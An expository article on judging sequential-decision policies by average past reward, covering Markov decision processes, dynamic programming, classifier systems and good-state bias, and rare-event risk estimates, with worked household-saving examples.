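# Judging learned policies by their average past reward, and what dynamic programming can correct

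## Sequential decisions, policies and the averages used to judge them

In a sequential decision problem, today's choice changes the situation the decision-maker faces tomorrow. A household that spends its savings this month has less to fall back on next month, and a bus company that puts off replacing an engine runs a higher risk of a breakdown later. One way to judge policies, or ways of deciding, is to compute the average reward each has earned so far and keep those with the highest averages. This takes little computation. Dynamic programming, which Richard Bellman set out in the 1950s, is a more thorough method that finds the best choice for every situation that could arise.

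The two can disagree. Explaining why requires the standard model of a sequential decision problem and a distinction between at least three quantities that are all called an "average".

### A household that spends or saves

The standard model for sequential decisions is the Markov decision process. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore of how programs learn by trial and error, defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each possible next state. A state includes everything about the present situation that is relevant to future rewards and transitions. The process is called "Markov" because, once the present state and action are known, the earlier history doesn't improve the forecast.

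Economists often use a household as their example. In Howitt and Özak's *Adaptive Consumption Behavior*, the household starts each period with some wealth, spends part of it, and then receives a random income. It cannot borrow and earns no interest, so next period's wealth is this period's wealth minus spending plus the new income.

A version small enough to solve by hand has all the same parts. Suppose the household's monthly income is either 1 or 3 (thousand dollars, say), with equal probability and regardless of what came before. It has to spend at least 1 each month and can carry at most 1 over to the next. The state is its cash at the start of a month, including new income, which is therefore 1, 2, 3 or 4. The action is either to spend everything or to save 1, except that a household with cash of 1 must spend it. The reward is the satisfaction from the month's spending: 0 for spending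 1, 6 for spending 2, 8 for spending 3 and 9 for spending 4. Each extra thousand adds less satisfaction because money matters most to a household that is short of it. If the household spends everything, the transition is to 1 or 3 the next month; if it saves 1, the transition is to 2 or 4.

The discount factor, usually written β, sets how much a later reward counts today. With monthly steps and β = 0.9, a reward next month counts 0.9 times as much as the same reward now, and a reward in two months counts 0.81 times as much. Kaelbling and colleagues say β can be interpreted as an interest rate, as the probability of surviving another step, or just as a mathematical device that keeps an infinite sum finite.

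A policy gives an action for every state. Uhlig and Lettau (1999), in *Rules of Thumb versus Dynamic Programming*, define a rule as a fixed mapping from a subset of the states to actions. For example, the rule "with 3 or more, save 1" applies when the household has 3 or 4 but gives no action when it has 1 or 2. Together with the rule "with 2 or less, spend everything", it forms a policy, which we can call the saving policy. The single rule "always spend everything" applies in every state, so it is a policy by itself (the spending policy).

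If the household keeps to one policy, the share of months it spends in each state approaches a fixed value over time. Those shares are the policy's visit distribution. Under the spending policy, the household has 1 in half of all months and 3 in the other half, and never 2 or 4. Under the saving policy, it spends a quarter of its time in each of the four states. It saves exactly when its latest income was 3, so this month's cash depends on two independent incomes, last month's and this month's, with four equally likely combinations. The incomes are the same in both cases, so the visit distribution depends on the policy as well as on the world. This greatly affects what we can learn from an average.

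In larger models, the visit distribution is usually estimated by simulation. QuantEcon's *Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of an online economics textbook, solves a savings problem with 200 levels of wealth and five of income, runs the best policy for a million periods, and counts how often each level of wealth occurs. The histogram also approximates the distribution of wealth across many households that follow the same policy but face independent random shocks.

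### The Bellman equation and how to solve it

The value function of a policy gives, for each state, the expected discounted reward from that state onwards. For the small household, it consists of four numbers. A policy is optimal if its value in every state is at least as high as that of any other policy. Because a policy can prescribe a different action in each state, it can combine the best plan for a poor household with the best plan for a rich one. Bellman proved that an optimal policy always exists in discounted problems of this kind.

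The values of the optimal policy solve the Bellman equation:

v(s) = max over a of [u(s,a) + β E v(s')]

Here s is the present state, a the action, u(s,a) the immediate reward, s' the next state, and E the expectation over possible next states. The value of a state is the immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state, when the household chooses the action that makes this total largest. QuantEcon describes the equation as reducing a problem with an infinite future to one with two periods, the present and everything after. Because v appears on both sides, one cannot work out the value of having 3 without already knowing the values of having 2 and 4.

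If there is a last month, the difficulty goes away, because one can work backwards from it, a method called backward induction. In the last month saving is pointless, so the household spends everything, and the four states are worth 0, 6, 8 and 9. If the household has 3 in the month before, spending it all brings 8 at once. The household then enters the last month with 1 or 3, worth 0 or 8, which averages 4 and discounts to 3.6, for a total of 11.6. Saving 1 brings only 6 at once, but the household enters the last month with 2 or 4, worth 6 or 9, which averages 7.5 and discounts to 6.75. The total is 12.75, so the household should save. With cash of 2 it should spend, because spending is worth 9.6 and saving 6.75. After doing this for every state, one repeats the calculation for the month before that. The best action can change as the end comes nearer, since a household with 3 should save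 in the second-to-last month and spend everything in the last.

Where there is no last month, value iteration does the job. It goes as follows:

1. Guess a value for every state. Zero will do.
2. Put the guesses into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation and work out the total for every action in every state.
3. Take the best total in each state as the new guess, and go back to step 2.

If the starting guess is zero, the first two sweeps give the same numbers as the last two months of the finite problem, because k sweeps solve a problem with k months left. Each sweep multiplies the influence of the starting guess by at most 0.9, so that influence shrinks toward zero and the numbers converge. For the small household, they converge to the values in the third column.

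| Cash at start of month | Best action | Value under the best policy | Value under the spending policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | spend 1 (no choice) | 43.2 | 36 |
| 2 | spend everything | 49.2 | 42 |
| 3 | save 1 | 52.8 | 44 |
| 4 | save 1 | 54.8 | 45 |

The saving policy is optimal, which can be checked line by line. With 3, for example, saving brings 52.8 (6 plus 0.9 times the average of 49.2 and 54.8), while spending everything brings 51.2 (8 plus 0.9 times the average of 43.2 and 52.8).

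The actions become optimal much sooner than the values converge. Every choice is optimal from the second sweep onwards, but it takes 37 sweeps for all four values to come within 1 of their final figures. Kaelbling and colleagues note that this pattern is common in practice. They also give a test for when to stop. If no state's value changed by more than ε in the latest sweep, the policy read off the values falls short of the best by at most 2εβ/(1−β) in any state. With β = 0.9 that is 18ε, and the bound gets looser as β approaches 1.

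Policy iteration, an alternative to value iteration, starts from a policy instead of a guess at the values. It computes the policy's value in every state, changes the action wherever a different first step would do better, and repeats until nothing changes. If the small household starts from the spending policy, one round of changes is enough. With 3 in hand, saving once and then returning to the spending policy is worth 45.15, compared with 44 for spending, so the action changes to saving. With 2 in hand, saving once is worth 39.15, compared with 42 for spending, so the household still spends.

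Both methods compute a value for every state, including states the household has never been in. A household on the spending policy has no months with 2 or 4 in its accounts, yet whether saving is worthwhile depends on what it would do with those amounts. Both methods require knowing the transition probabilities and going through all the states, which takes a lot of computation in large problems. In *Has dynamic programming improved decision making?*, Rust (2018) says that dynamic programming has revolutionized economics, engineering and artificial intelligence, but that people seldom use it to improve actual decisions.

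### Three averages

Most decision-makers, then, have a record of the state, action and reward at each step rather than a value function. One can compute at least three averages from such a record, and they are easy to confuse because all of them are called average past reward.

Take first the long-run average reward of one policy that runs alone. Dewanto, Dunn and colleagues (2020), in *Average-reward model-free reinforcement learning*, write it as a sum over states, in which the share of time that the policy spends in each state multiplies the reward that the policy earns there:

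average reward = sum over s of [visit share of s × reward in s]

For the spending policy, this average is half of 0 plus half of 8, or 4 a month. For the saving policy, it is a quarter each of 0, 6, 6 and 8, or 5 a month. The household can use these averages to see which of the two complete plans would serve it better if it adopted one for good. The comparison is fair because each policy is judged on the states it brings about, so the spending policy is rightly marked down if it often leaves the household poor. The average is also closely related to the value function. Weighting the four optimal values by the visit distribution gives 50, and multiplying that by 1−β, which is 0.1, gives the saving policy's average of 5 a month.

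The long-run average and the discounted value can still rank policies differently, because the long-run average ignores anything that happens only at the start. Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with three courses of action. At a discount factor of 0.9, their values are 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the second is best. By long-run average the third is best, at 11 a step, because its larger rewards start later and then continue. The rankings differ because the two measures give different weight to the near future, so more data would not resolve the difference.

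Averaging a log that several policies produced gives a different number. Suppose that two households, one on the spending policy and one on the saving policy, pool equally long account books. The mean reward in the pooled book is 4.5, which is neither policy's long-run average. If the saving household had kept its book for three times as long as the other, the mean would be 4.75, even though neither household had behaved differently. The pooled mean measures how well things went over the period, given whatever people happened to be doing. An accountant may want to know that, but someone choosing a policy first needs to separate the entries by the policy that produced them.

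The last average is of the rewards earned while one rule was in use. In the saving household's book, "With 3 or more, save 1" was in use in the months that began with 3 or 4, when the rewards were 6 and 8, so its average is 7. "With 2 or less, spend everything" was in use in the months that began with 1 or 2, when the rewards were 0 and 6, so its average is 3. These averages measure how good the months were when each rule was in use, not how much the rule contributed. One average is more than twice the other, even though both rules belong to the optimal policy and no other action would do better in any of the states where they apply.

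The last average has a second problem. The benefit of saving arrives a month late, and by then the household may be following the other rule, so the benefit is credited to that rule instead. When a household with 3 saves 1 and then has a bad month, it starts that month with 2 instead of 1, but if it is now following "spend everything", the reward of 6 is recorded under that rule. Kaelbling and colleagues call this the temporal credit assignment problem and consider it the biggest problem a learning program faces.

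A learner who tries rules one at a time without knowing the transition probabilities will find each rule's average past reward the easiest record to keep. Uhlig and Lettau asked in 1999 whether a learner who keeps the rules with the best averages ends up with the optimal policy.

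## How averaging past rewards favours rules used in good states

The learner does not always end up with the optimal policy. Uhlig and Lettau found that comparing rules by their average past reward can favour rules that apply only in good states, an error they named good-state bias. A rule that the learner uses only when rewards are high anyway builds up a high average, while a better rule that also applies in bad states gets a lower one. The learner may then reject the better rule even in good states, where it would have brought more reward.

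How the averages form depends on the learning method. Uhlig and Lettau used a variant of the classifier system, a type of learning program that John Holland developed.

### Classifier systems and the bucket brigade

A classifier system consists of if-then rules that compete to decide what the program does next. QuantEcon's *Genetic Algorithms and Classifier Systems* describes the "if" part of a rule as a string of the symbols 0, 1 and #, where # matches either digit. Suppose two digits describe a household. The first is 1 if it has savings and 0 if not, and the second is 1 if its income this month is high and 0 if it is low. The condition 11 matches only a household with savings and a high income, #1 matches any household with a high income, and ## matches every household. Several rules can match the same state, so the program needs a way to choose among them.

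Each rule has a number called its strength, and the program chooses between rules by auction. *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm* (Holland, 1985) sets a rule's bid to its strength times its specificity times a small constant, such as 1/8. A rule's specificity is higher the fewer #s its condition contains. The rules with the highest bids win. The program subtracts each winning rule's bid from that rule's strength and adds the amount to the strengths of the rules that set up the situation one step earlier. When a reward arrives, the program adds it to the strengths of the rules that are active at the time.

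Holland compares a rule to a middleman, who pays suppliers, collects from customers and must at least break even to stay in business. Suppose a rule has a strength of 80 and bids 10. If it wins, it gives up its bid and its strength drops to 70. If it then receives a reward of 4 and the next winner's bid of 9, its strength rises to 83. The bid is a fixed fraction of the strength, here one eighth, so the two grow together until the bid equals the rule's average income. With an average income of 13, that happens at a strength of 104.

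This procedure, the bucket brigade, is meant to credit early choices that made a later reward possible. It requires no memory of long sequences, because each payment links only two consecutive steps. But credit moves back one step per repetition, so a rule n steps before the reward needs about n repetitions to benefit. Holland speeds this up with a general rule that stays active throughout a plan. In his example, a "going home" rule is active from departure to arrival. Its strength rises on arrival, and the next time the plan starts, part of that gain goes directly to the rule that began the plan. The bucket brigade also eliminates rules that come before a profitable rule without creating the conditions it needs, since they keep paying bids and often get nothing back.

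According to Holland, strength estimates "the rule's usefulness in the contexts in which it is activated". Once strengths have settled, each rule's bid equals its average income in the situations where it won. Specificity no longer affects the auction, because if two rules have the same average income, the one with twice the specificity ends up with half the strength and makes the same bid. The difficulty is that the auction compares these average incomes even though the rules may have earned them in very different situations.

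### One strength for each rule

Howitt and Özak describe how Uhlig and Lettau's variant adjusts strengths. If the learner always follows the strongest rule available, each period goes like this:

1. Find the rules that apply in the present state, follow the one with the highest strength, and collect the reward.
2. In the next period, find the strongest applicable rule in the new state.
3. Multiply that rule's strength by the discount factor β and add the reward from step 1.
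4. Move the strength of the rule used in step 1 part of the way towards this total.

In symbols, the update is

S ← S + α[u + βS' − S]

where S is the strength of the rule just used, u the reward, S' the strength of the rule that comes next, and α a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the move. If α is 1 at a rule's first use, 1/2 at its second, 1/3 at its third and so on, the strength is simply the average of all the totals so far.

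A strength stops drifting once it equals the average total over the periods in which the learner used the rule:

strength of a rule = sum over s of [share of the rule's uses that fell in s × (reward in s + β × expected strength of the next rule)]

Like the Bellman equation, this equation has a reward plus a discounted term for future reward on its right-hand side. But it gives one number to each rule, averaged over all the states in which the learner used that rule, rather than a value to each state. When two rules compete in a state, the learner compares their averages, each of which may come mostly from other states.

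Hayashi and Suematsu, who designed their own classifier system, treat the whole approach as learning with hidden states. This description fits well because the strength the learner updates after acting doesn't record which state it was in, even though the learner may have seen the state when it acted.

### Two states and two rules

The error can occur with only two rules. Suppose every period is good (G) or bad (B) with equal probability, whatever the learner does, and β is 0.9. Rule 1 applies only in G and gives a reward of 8. Rule 2 applies in both states and gives 10 in G and 0 in B. The learner has a choice only in G, where rule 2 gives 2 more than rule 1, so the best policy is to always follow rule 2. Its average reward is 5 per period.

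Suppose the learner starts with a strength of 20 for rule 1 and 10 for rule 2. Each update moves the strength of the rule just used a tenth of the way toward a total, which is the reward plus 0.9 times the strength of the next rule used. In a good period, the learner follows rule 1 and gets 8. If the next period is bad, it has to follow rule 2, so the total for rule 1 is 8 plus 0.9 times 10, or 17, and its strength falls from 20 to 19.7. Rule 2 brings 0 in the bad period. If a good period comes next, the learner follows rule 1 again, so the total for rule 2 is 0.9 times 19.7, or 17.73, and its strength rises from 10 to 10.77.

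If rule 1 stays ahead, the learner uses rule 1 in every good period and rule 2 in every bad one. Let A be the average of the two strengths. The next period is equally likely to be good or bad, so future rewards add 0.9A to both strengths. Rule 1's strength settles at 8 + 0.9A and rule 2's at 0.9A. Averaging these gives A = 4 + 0.9A, so A is 40 and the strengths are 44 and 36.

Rule 1 has the higher strength, as assumed, so the ranking is self-confirming. But rule 2's strength comes only from bad periods. In a good period, the learner therefore compares rule 1's strength of 44, earned in good periods, with rule 2's strength of 36, earned in bad ones. It has no record of what rule 2 would bring in a good period, which it needs to know to choose between them.

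| Ranking | Rule 1 used in | Rule 2 used in | Strength of rule 1 | Strength of rule 2 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 first | G | B | 44 | 36 | 4 |
| Rule 2 first | no state | G and B | 53 if tried, otherwise unchanged | 50 | 5 |

If rule 2 ranks first, the learner uses it in every period. Its strength equals 5 plus 0.9 times itself, so it is 50. Rule 1 is never used, so its strength stays at its starting value. As long as that value is below 50, the learner keeps to the best policy.

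This good outcome depends on the learner never experimenting. Suppose it tries rule 1 once in a good period, gets 8, and then returns to rule 2. Its total is 8 + 0.9 × 50 = 53. Rule 2 would have earned 2 more, for a total of 55, but the trial of rule 1 still scores higher than rule 2's strength of 50. This is because rule 2's strength is the average of its worth in good periods (55) and bad ones (45), while rule 1 was tried only in a good period.

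If the learner takes the result of its first trial as rule 1's strength, rule 1 overtakes rule 2 at once. If rule 1 starts at 0 and each trial moves its strength a tenth of the way towards 53, it overtakes rule 2 at about the 28th trial. From then on, rule 2 loses its good periods and its strength falls from 50 towards 36, while rule 1's falls from 53 towards 44. The average reward drops from 5 to 4. The learner could notice that both strengths are falling, but it chooses only by their ranking, which now favours rule 1 by a wider margin.

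More experimenting would not undo the mistake. Suppose the learner ranks rule 1 first but occasionally tries rule 2 in a good period. Each trial earns 10, but that 10 is averaged with the zeros from the bad periods. Even if the learner used rule 2 in every good period, rule 2's rewards would average only 5, compared with 8 for rule 1, and future rewards add the same amount to both. The learner would also still arrive at 44 and 36 if it recorded the actual discounted rewards that followed each use, so the mistake does not come from using the next rule's strength as a stand-in for the future.

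In a classifier system, rule 2 would be a general rule and rule 1 a more specific exception to it. Holland expected such exceptions to help. He argued that a general rule is often wrong, and that an exception that takes over in those cases improves the outcome and prevents the general rule's losses. Here the exception takes over in the cases where the general rule does best, leaving it with only its losses. The general rule's strength then falls, which makes the takeover look justified. *Classifier Fitness Based on Accuracy* introduced a later design that rates rules by how accurately they predict rewards instead of by how large the rewards are.

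### When one rule saves and another spends

In the two-state example, the learner's choice does not affect the next state. When the choice does affect the next state, a rule's strength can be misleading in another way, even if the records of two competing rules come from exactly the same state.

Saving is the obvious case, because the reward from spending the savings is often credited to another rule. The bucket brigade is supposed to correct for this by passing credit back, but the credit is the next rule's strength, an average that doesn't depend on how much money the household carries forward.

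The household with cash of 1 to 4 can show the size of the problem. Its income is 1 or 3 with equal probability, and spending 1, 2, 3 or 4 brings a reward of 0, 6, 8 or 9. Give it three rules:

- "spend at 3": with cash of 3, spend everything
- "save at 3": with cash of 3, save 1
- "spend otherwise": with cash of 1, 2 or 4, spend everything

"Spend at 3" and "save at 3" apply in the same state, so neither gains an advantage from being used in better states. If "spend at 3" ranks first, the household has cash of either 1 or 3 each month. The strengths settle at 44 for "spend at 3" and 36 for "spend otherwise", which the household has used only with cash of 1. If it now tries "save at 3", it gets 6 and starts the next month with 2 or 4. The rule for that month is "spend otherwise", so the recorded total is 6 plus 0.9 times 36, or 38.4, and saving seems far worse than spending, which has a strength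 of 44.

Saving once and then going back to spending is actually worth 45.15, more than 44. The record is too low because the strength of 36 reflects months that began with 1, and this month begins with 2 or 4. The household will get 6 or 9 from spending instead of 0, but that reward raises the strength of "spend otherwise".

Even a household that starts with the better policy will switch to spending at 3 if it occasionally tries doing so. If "save at 3" ranks first for a long time, its strength settles at about 46.0. The strength of "spend otherwise" settles at about 44.5, higher than before because the household now often has 2 or 4 to spend. A single trial of "spend at 3" then records a total of 48.7, because it brings 8 at once and also draws on these higher strengths. The true value of saving is higher, at about 48.4 against 47.6 for spending, and the switch lowers the household's average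 reward from 4.5 to 4 a month.

The two kinds of error can also cancel out. Suppose the household has only two rules, "with 3 or more, save 1" and "always spend everything". If it always spends, that rule has a strength of 40. Trying the saving rule with cash of 3 gives 6 + 0.9 × 40 = 42, so the household switches to saving when it has 3 or more. The resulting policy is optimal. The 42 is too low because it leaves out the benefit of starting the next month with more cash, but the 40 is lower still because it includes months when the household had only 1 to spend. Good-state bias happens to favour saving here, because the saving rule applies only when the household is well off. Whether the errors do harm therefore depends on which rules the learner has and where each applies.

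In *Rule of Thumb and Dynamic Programming*, a discussion paper that preceded their article, Lettau and Uhlig (1995) sum up the problem by saying that bad decisions in good times can "feel better" than good decisions in bad times. They suggest this may be why people spend so much of a temporary rise in income.

### Which policies the learner can settle on

Lettau and Uhlig also characterised every policy that this kind of learning can reach in the long run, provided that no two strengths end up equal. They built on a result about stochastic approximation, the mathematical theory of estimates that move a little with each noisy observation.

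For a small problem, one can find such policies with the method used above for two rules. One first assumes a ranking, which determines the rule the learner follows in each state, and solves for the strengths using one equation for each rule in use. One then checks whether the strengths come out in the assumed order. With two rules there are two rankings to check, but with ten there are more than 3.6 million.

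Lettau and Uhlig report that a learner can generally reach more than one policy. This can happen in the two-state example if rule 1 brings 3 in good periods instead of 8. If rule 1 ranks first, the strengths settle at 16.5 for rule 1 and 13.5 for rule 2, which confirms the ranking. If rule 2 ranks first, its strength is 50 as before and a trial of rule 1 is worth only 48, so this ranking is confirmed too. The first ranking brings an average of 1.5 a period and the second brings 5, but which one the learner ends up with depends on the starting strengths and on luck in the early periods.

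They also found that the outcome need not follow from a strict ranking of the rules. Suppose three states, X, Y and M, are equally likely. Rule A applies in X, where it earns a reward of 8, and in M, where it earns 3. Rule B applies in Y, where it earns 8, and in M, where it earns 0. The learner has a choice only in M, where A is better. But if A ranks first, the learner uses it in both X and M, and its rewards average 5.5. The learner then uses B only in Y, so B averages 8 and overtakes A. Once B ranks first, the learner uses it in M as well. B's average then falls to 4 while A's rises to 8, and A overtakes B.

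Neither ranking can last, because whichever rule ranks first is used in the bad state, which lowers its strength. The strengths end up tied at 60, with the learner following A in about two-thirds of the M periods and B in the rest. Each rule's rewards then average 6, so the learner keeps switching between A and B in M, although A always brings 3 more there.

Finally, the learner may miss the optimal policy even when it is available. In the two-state example, a learner with only rule 2 would follow the optimal policy and earn 5 a period, but adding rule 1 can lower this to 4. Howitt and Özak make the same point about Uhlig and Lettau's results on saving, where the classifier system did poorly although the optimal consumption rule was among the household's options. More generally, the rules with the highest individual strengths do not necessarily make up the best policy. Hayashi and Suematsu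 call this the "rule strength vs rule set performance problem" and count it among the reasons people became disappointed with classifier systems.

Lettau and Uhlig describe their own example of such a failure as robust, and the failure in the two-state example also occurs across a range of rewards. If rule 1 brings more than 5 in good periods, a learner that experiments now and then will end up ranking it first, which is a mistake whenever that reward is below 10. If rule 1 brings less than 5, either ranking can last.

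Modern reinforcement learning programs that face too many states to list also let groups of states share an estimate, much as a classifier system lets all the states where a rule applies share a strength. Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, constructed three small problems to explore the possible effects of this sharing. In each problem, a program chooses once between a left path and a right path, and each path passes through two more states. The rewards add up to 2 along the right path and 0 along the left in all three problems, which differ only in the order of the rewards.

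The program uses one estimate for both the first state on the left path and the second state on the right path, and another for both the first state on the right path and the second state on the left path. It fits the estimates to the states on its current path, compares the estimates for the two first states, takes the path that looks better, and repeats.

| Problem | Estimates while going left | Estimates while going right | Result |
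|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left 0, right 1 | left 3, right 2 | switches back and forth forever |
| 2 | left 0, right −1 | left −1, right 2 | stays on the path it starts with |
| 3 | left 0, right −1 | left 3, right 2 | always ends up on the left |

In the third problem, for example, the first state on the right path is worth 2 and the second is worth 3, because a loss of 1 comes before a gain of 3. The program learns both values correctly while it goes right. But the first state on the left shares its estimate with the second state on the right, so it also appears to be worth 3, and the program switches to the left. There it learns that the first state is worth 0 and the second −1. The first state on the right now also appears to be worth −1, so the program keeps going left. It has settled on the worse policy even though it could represent the better one and its estimates are correct for every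 state it visits.

The comparison with strengths is inexact because Young and Sutton's program, unlike a learner that keeps only strengths, knows where each action leads and looks one step ahead. Their problems are also constructed to show what can happen, so they do not indicate how often it does. But they do show that the three outcomes (an unstable choice, dependence on the starting point and a lasting preference for the worse policy) can also occur outside classifier systems. Young and Sutton add that the same behaviour can arise when neural networks produce the estimates, or when a program learns from complete sequences of rewards instead of from its own estimates of later states.

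### One rule for each state and action

The problem disappears if every rule applies in only one state and there is one rule for each action available there. A strength is then no longer an average over different states, and its resting point becomes

S(s,a) = u(s,a) + β E[highest strength in s']

This is the Bellman equation again, with a value for each action in each state instead of a single value for the state. Rules that compete in a state are now compared on their records in that state. The credit passed back also depends on the state the learner has reached, so a saving rule is credited for the cash it leaves behind. In the two-state example, rule 2 would become two rules, with strengths of 55 in G and 45 in B. Rule 1, with a strength of 53, would then lose to the new rule in G.

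Young and Sutton note that two standard learning methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, converge to the optimal values under reasonable conditions when they represent states exactly. One condition is that the learner keeps trying every action in every state. Otherwise, a few unlucky early results can make it stop choosing a good action permanently.

A problem with only one state also avoids good-state bias, because all records come from the same conditions. QuantEcon simulates a classifier system that chooses between two slot-machine arms with average payoffs of 3 and 1. The strengths settle close to these averages and rank the arms correctly. The program still pulls the better arm only 75 per cent of the time, because it chooses each arm with a probability proportional to its strength. It loses reward because of how it chooses, whereas the learner in the two-state example always chooses the strongest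 rule and goes wrong because the strengths are biased.

Holland recommended general rules with exceptions partly because they require fewer rules than a list with separate rules for every state. The small household needs only seven rules to cover every action in every state. But a savings problem with 200 levels of wealth and five of income has 1,000 states, and with ten possible spending levels in each state, the household would need 10,000 rules, each with its own strength. It would also have to try each rule many times, since what it learned at one level of wealth would not directly change its strengths at the next.

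## Frequent states, rare states and what an average leaves out

Giving every state its own rules removes good-state bias, but it doesn't determine how much each state should count in a single score for the whole policy. The long-run average reward uses visit weighting, which means that each state's weight is its share of visits. A state with 1 per cent of the visits gets 1 per cent of the weight, however much is at stake there.

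A heuristic is a simple rule adopted without proof that it is optimal. One that applies in every state might earn 0.1 more than a more careful policy in 99 per cent of visits and 5 less in the other 1 per cent. If both policies encounter the states with the same frequencies, the heuristic's average reward is 0.99 × 0.1 − 0.01 × 5 = 0.049 higher. If the rare state makes up 5 per cent of visits instead, the heuristic's average is 0.155 lower. The ranking flips when the rare state makes up just under 2 per cent of visits, even though the heuristic performs the same in each state.

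Good-state bias has no effect here because both policies face the same mix of states. The rare state could also be a good one, such as an opportunity in which the careful policy earns 105 and the heuristic earns 100. The heuristic would still earn 5 less in that state.

Good-state bias doesn't require the good state to be frequent. In the earlier example, good and bad periods were equally common. Rule 1 earned 8 in good periods only, while rule 2 earned 10 in good periods and 0 in bad ones. The table varies the share of good periods for a learner that follows rule 2 and occasionally tries rule 1.

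| Share of good periods | Strength of rule 2 | Total recorded when the learner tries rule 1 | Reward lost per period if rule 1 takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 17 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 50 | 53 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 90 | 89 | 1.8 |

The bias is strongest when good periods are rare, because the many bad periods lower rule 2's average. When 90 per cent of periods are good, rule 2 keeps its lead. The mistake is most likely when good periods are rare, but it also loses the least reward then, because the learner has few good periods in which to choose wrongly.

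### When the average is the right measure

Visit weighting is not an error in itself. Someone who has to choose between two policies should go by the average if four things hold:

- they will use the chosen policy throughout
- they will meet the states in the same proportions as in the evaluation
- they have enough data to estimate the average
- they don't mind how the losses fall, over time or between people

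A bus company comparing two maintenance schedules for a large fleet might come close to meeting all of them. Even then, the average only ranks whole policies. In the example above, a policy that followed the heuristic in ordinary states and the careful policy in the rare one would lead the careful policy by 0.099, twice the heuristic's lead, as long as the mix of states stayed the same.

People often break the requirement to use one policy throughout by taking over from a heuristic when a case looks difficult. Suppose the rare state makes up 5 per cent of visits and an operator takes over in four out of five of them. Of every 100 visits, the heuristic then handles 95 ordinary ones and one rare one, and it is 0.047 ahead on its record. A manager who removes the operator because of this record will end up 0.155 behind.

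Changes in the world can alter the proportions of states, and so can the policy itself. Suppose the bus company tries a schedule that replaces engines later. During the first year most engines are still young, so the company saves on replacements and sees few breakdowns. The schedule eventually leads to old engines, but they will appear after the trial has ended. Reweighting the log can adjust for new proportions only if the log contains the states in question.

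An average does not show how losses are distributed. A policy that earns 0.8 every time has the same average as one that earns 1 in 999 decisions out of 1,000 and loses 199 in the other. A large insurer could be indifferent between them. A firm that pays out its profits and keeps reserves of 100 would go bankrupt at the first loss, and it has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 decisions without one. The average would count bankruptcy if the model included it as a state with no further rewards, but the books of a firm that is still in business contain no such state. Losses can also fall on different people. A hospital rule can have a good average because it saves most patients a little time, even if it seriously harms a few, and the average does not show whether that is acceptable.

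### Records too short to contain the rare state

Getting enough data is hardest when losses are rare and large. Suppose a heuristic earns 1 in ordinary states and loses 500 in a state that occurs with probability 0.001. Its true mean reward is 0.999 − 0.5, or 0.499. A careful policy that earns 0.8 in every state is therefore better.

In 500 independent decisions, the chance that the rare state never appears is 0.999 to the power of 500, or about 0.61. If it never appears, the heuristic averages 1 and beats the careful policy. If it appears once, the heuristic's average drops to about 0, and if it appears twice, to about −1. No record of 500 decisions can therefore give an average close to the true 0.499. The average is about 0.5 too high in roughly 61% of records and at least 0.5 too low in the rest.

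| Number of decisions | Chance that the heuristic has the higher average |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 0.61 |
| 2,000 | 0.14 |
| 5,000 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that each decision is independent of the last, while in a sequential problem bad states tend to persist. If the rare state still takes up one decision in 1,000 but lasts for ten decisions on average, it arrives only about once in 10,000 decisions. The chance of missing it in 500 consecutive decisions is then about 95 per cent.

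A clean record puts a limit on how common failures can be. If the failure rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n, which equals 0.05 when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this formula to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, with 3/n as the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval when n is above 30. After 500 clean decisions, the limit is 0.006. If the failure rate were any higher, a clean run of this length would happen less than one time in 20. This doesn't mean that the rate is probably near 0.006.

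The heuristic beats the careful policy only if it fails less than about once in 2,500 decisions, because each failure cancels the gain of 0.2 per decision from about 2,500 others. Bringing the limit on its failure rate down that far would take about 7,500 clean decisions. Someone also has to know how large the loss would be, which can't be learned from a clean record. If the loss were 5,000 instead of 500, about 75,000 clean decisions would be needed.

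The formula is less suitable as an input to further calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that its pessimism compounds when people combine several such limits. If an engineer lists ten kinds of failure and sees none of them in 500 trials, adding the ten limits gives 6 per cent, yet the same trials limit the chance of any failure to 0.6 per cent. The paper also warns that mixing methods can make comparisons incoherent. For example, a treatment with no deaths in 500 cases might get the limit of 0.006, while one with a single death in 500 gets the plain estimate of 0.002 and so appears safer.

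*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues instead for Bayesian estimates, which combine the record with a prior, a statement of how likely each failure rate seemed beforehand. The choice of prior matters much more when the record contains no failures. After 500 clean decisions, two standard priors meant to express ignorance, the uniform and the Jeffreys, give expected failure rates of about 0.002 and 0.001. The heuristic's expected reward is then about 0 under the uniform prior and 0.5 under the Jeffreys prior. The paper therefore recommends using whatever is already known, and holds that it is "better to be candid than conservative". Someone who knew that similar devices fail about once in 10,000 uses, and gave this knowledge the weight of 10,000 trials, would expect the heuristic to earn 0.95 and would choose it. That conclusion depends almost entirely on whether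 the devices are in fact similar.

### The hot stove effect

The calculations so far assume a fixed number of decisions. But most learners decide as they go whether to continue with a policy, and they stop when the results are bad. A learner that drops a policy gets no more data on it, so it never finds out whether the bad results were bad luck. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and afterwards avoided cold ones too.

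Denrell and March offer this as another explanation for why people and organisations seem to dislike risk and change. Suppose a safe option always pays 0 and a risky one pays 1 or −1 with equal probability, so both average 0. Each learner starts with the risky option and keeps choosing it until its average payoff so far falls below 0. Half of the learners stop after the first try, about 92 per cent have stopped by the hundredth, and given enough time practically all of them do. An observer would see people who had come to prefer safety, although none of them disliked risk at the start.

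Only underestimates persist, because a learner that underestimates an option stops choosing it and gets no new results to correct the error. When it overestimates an option, it keeps choosing it, and the new results correct the estimate. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to learners that choose a seemingly inferior option less often without abandoning it.

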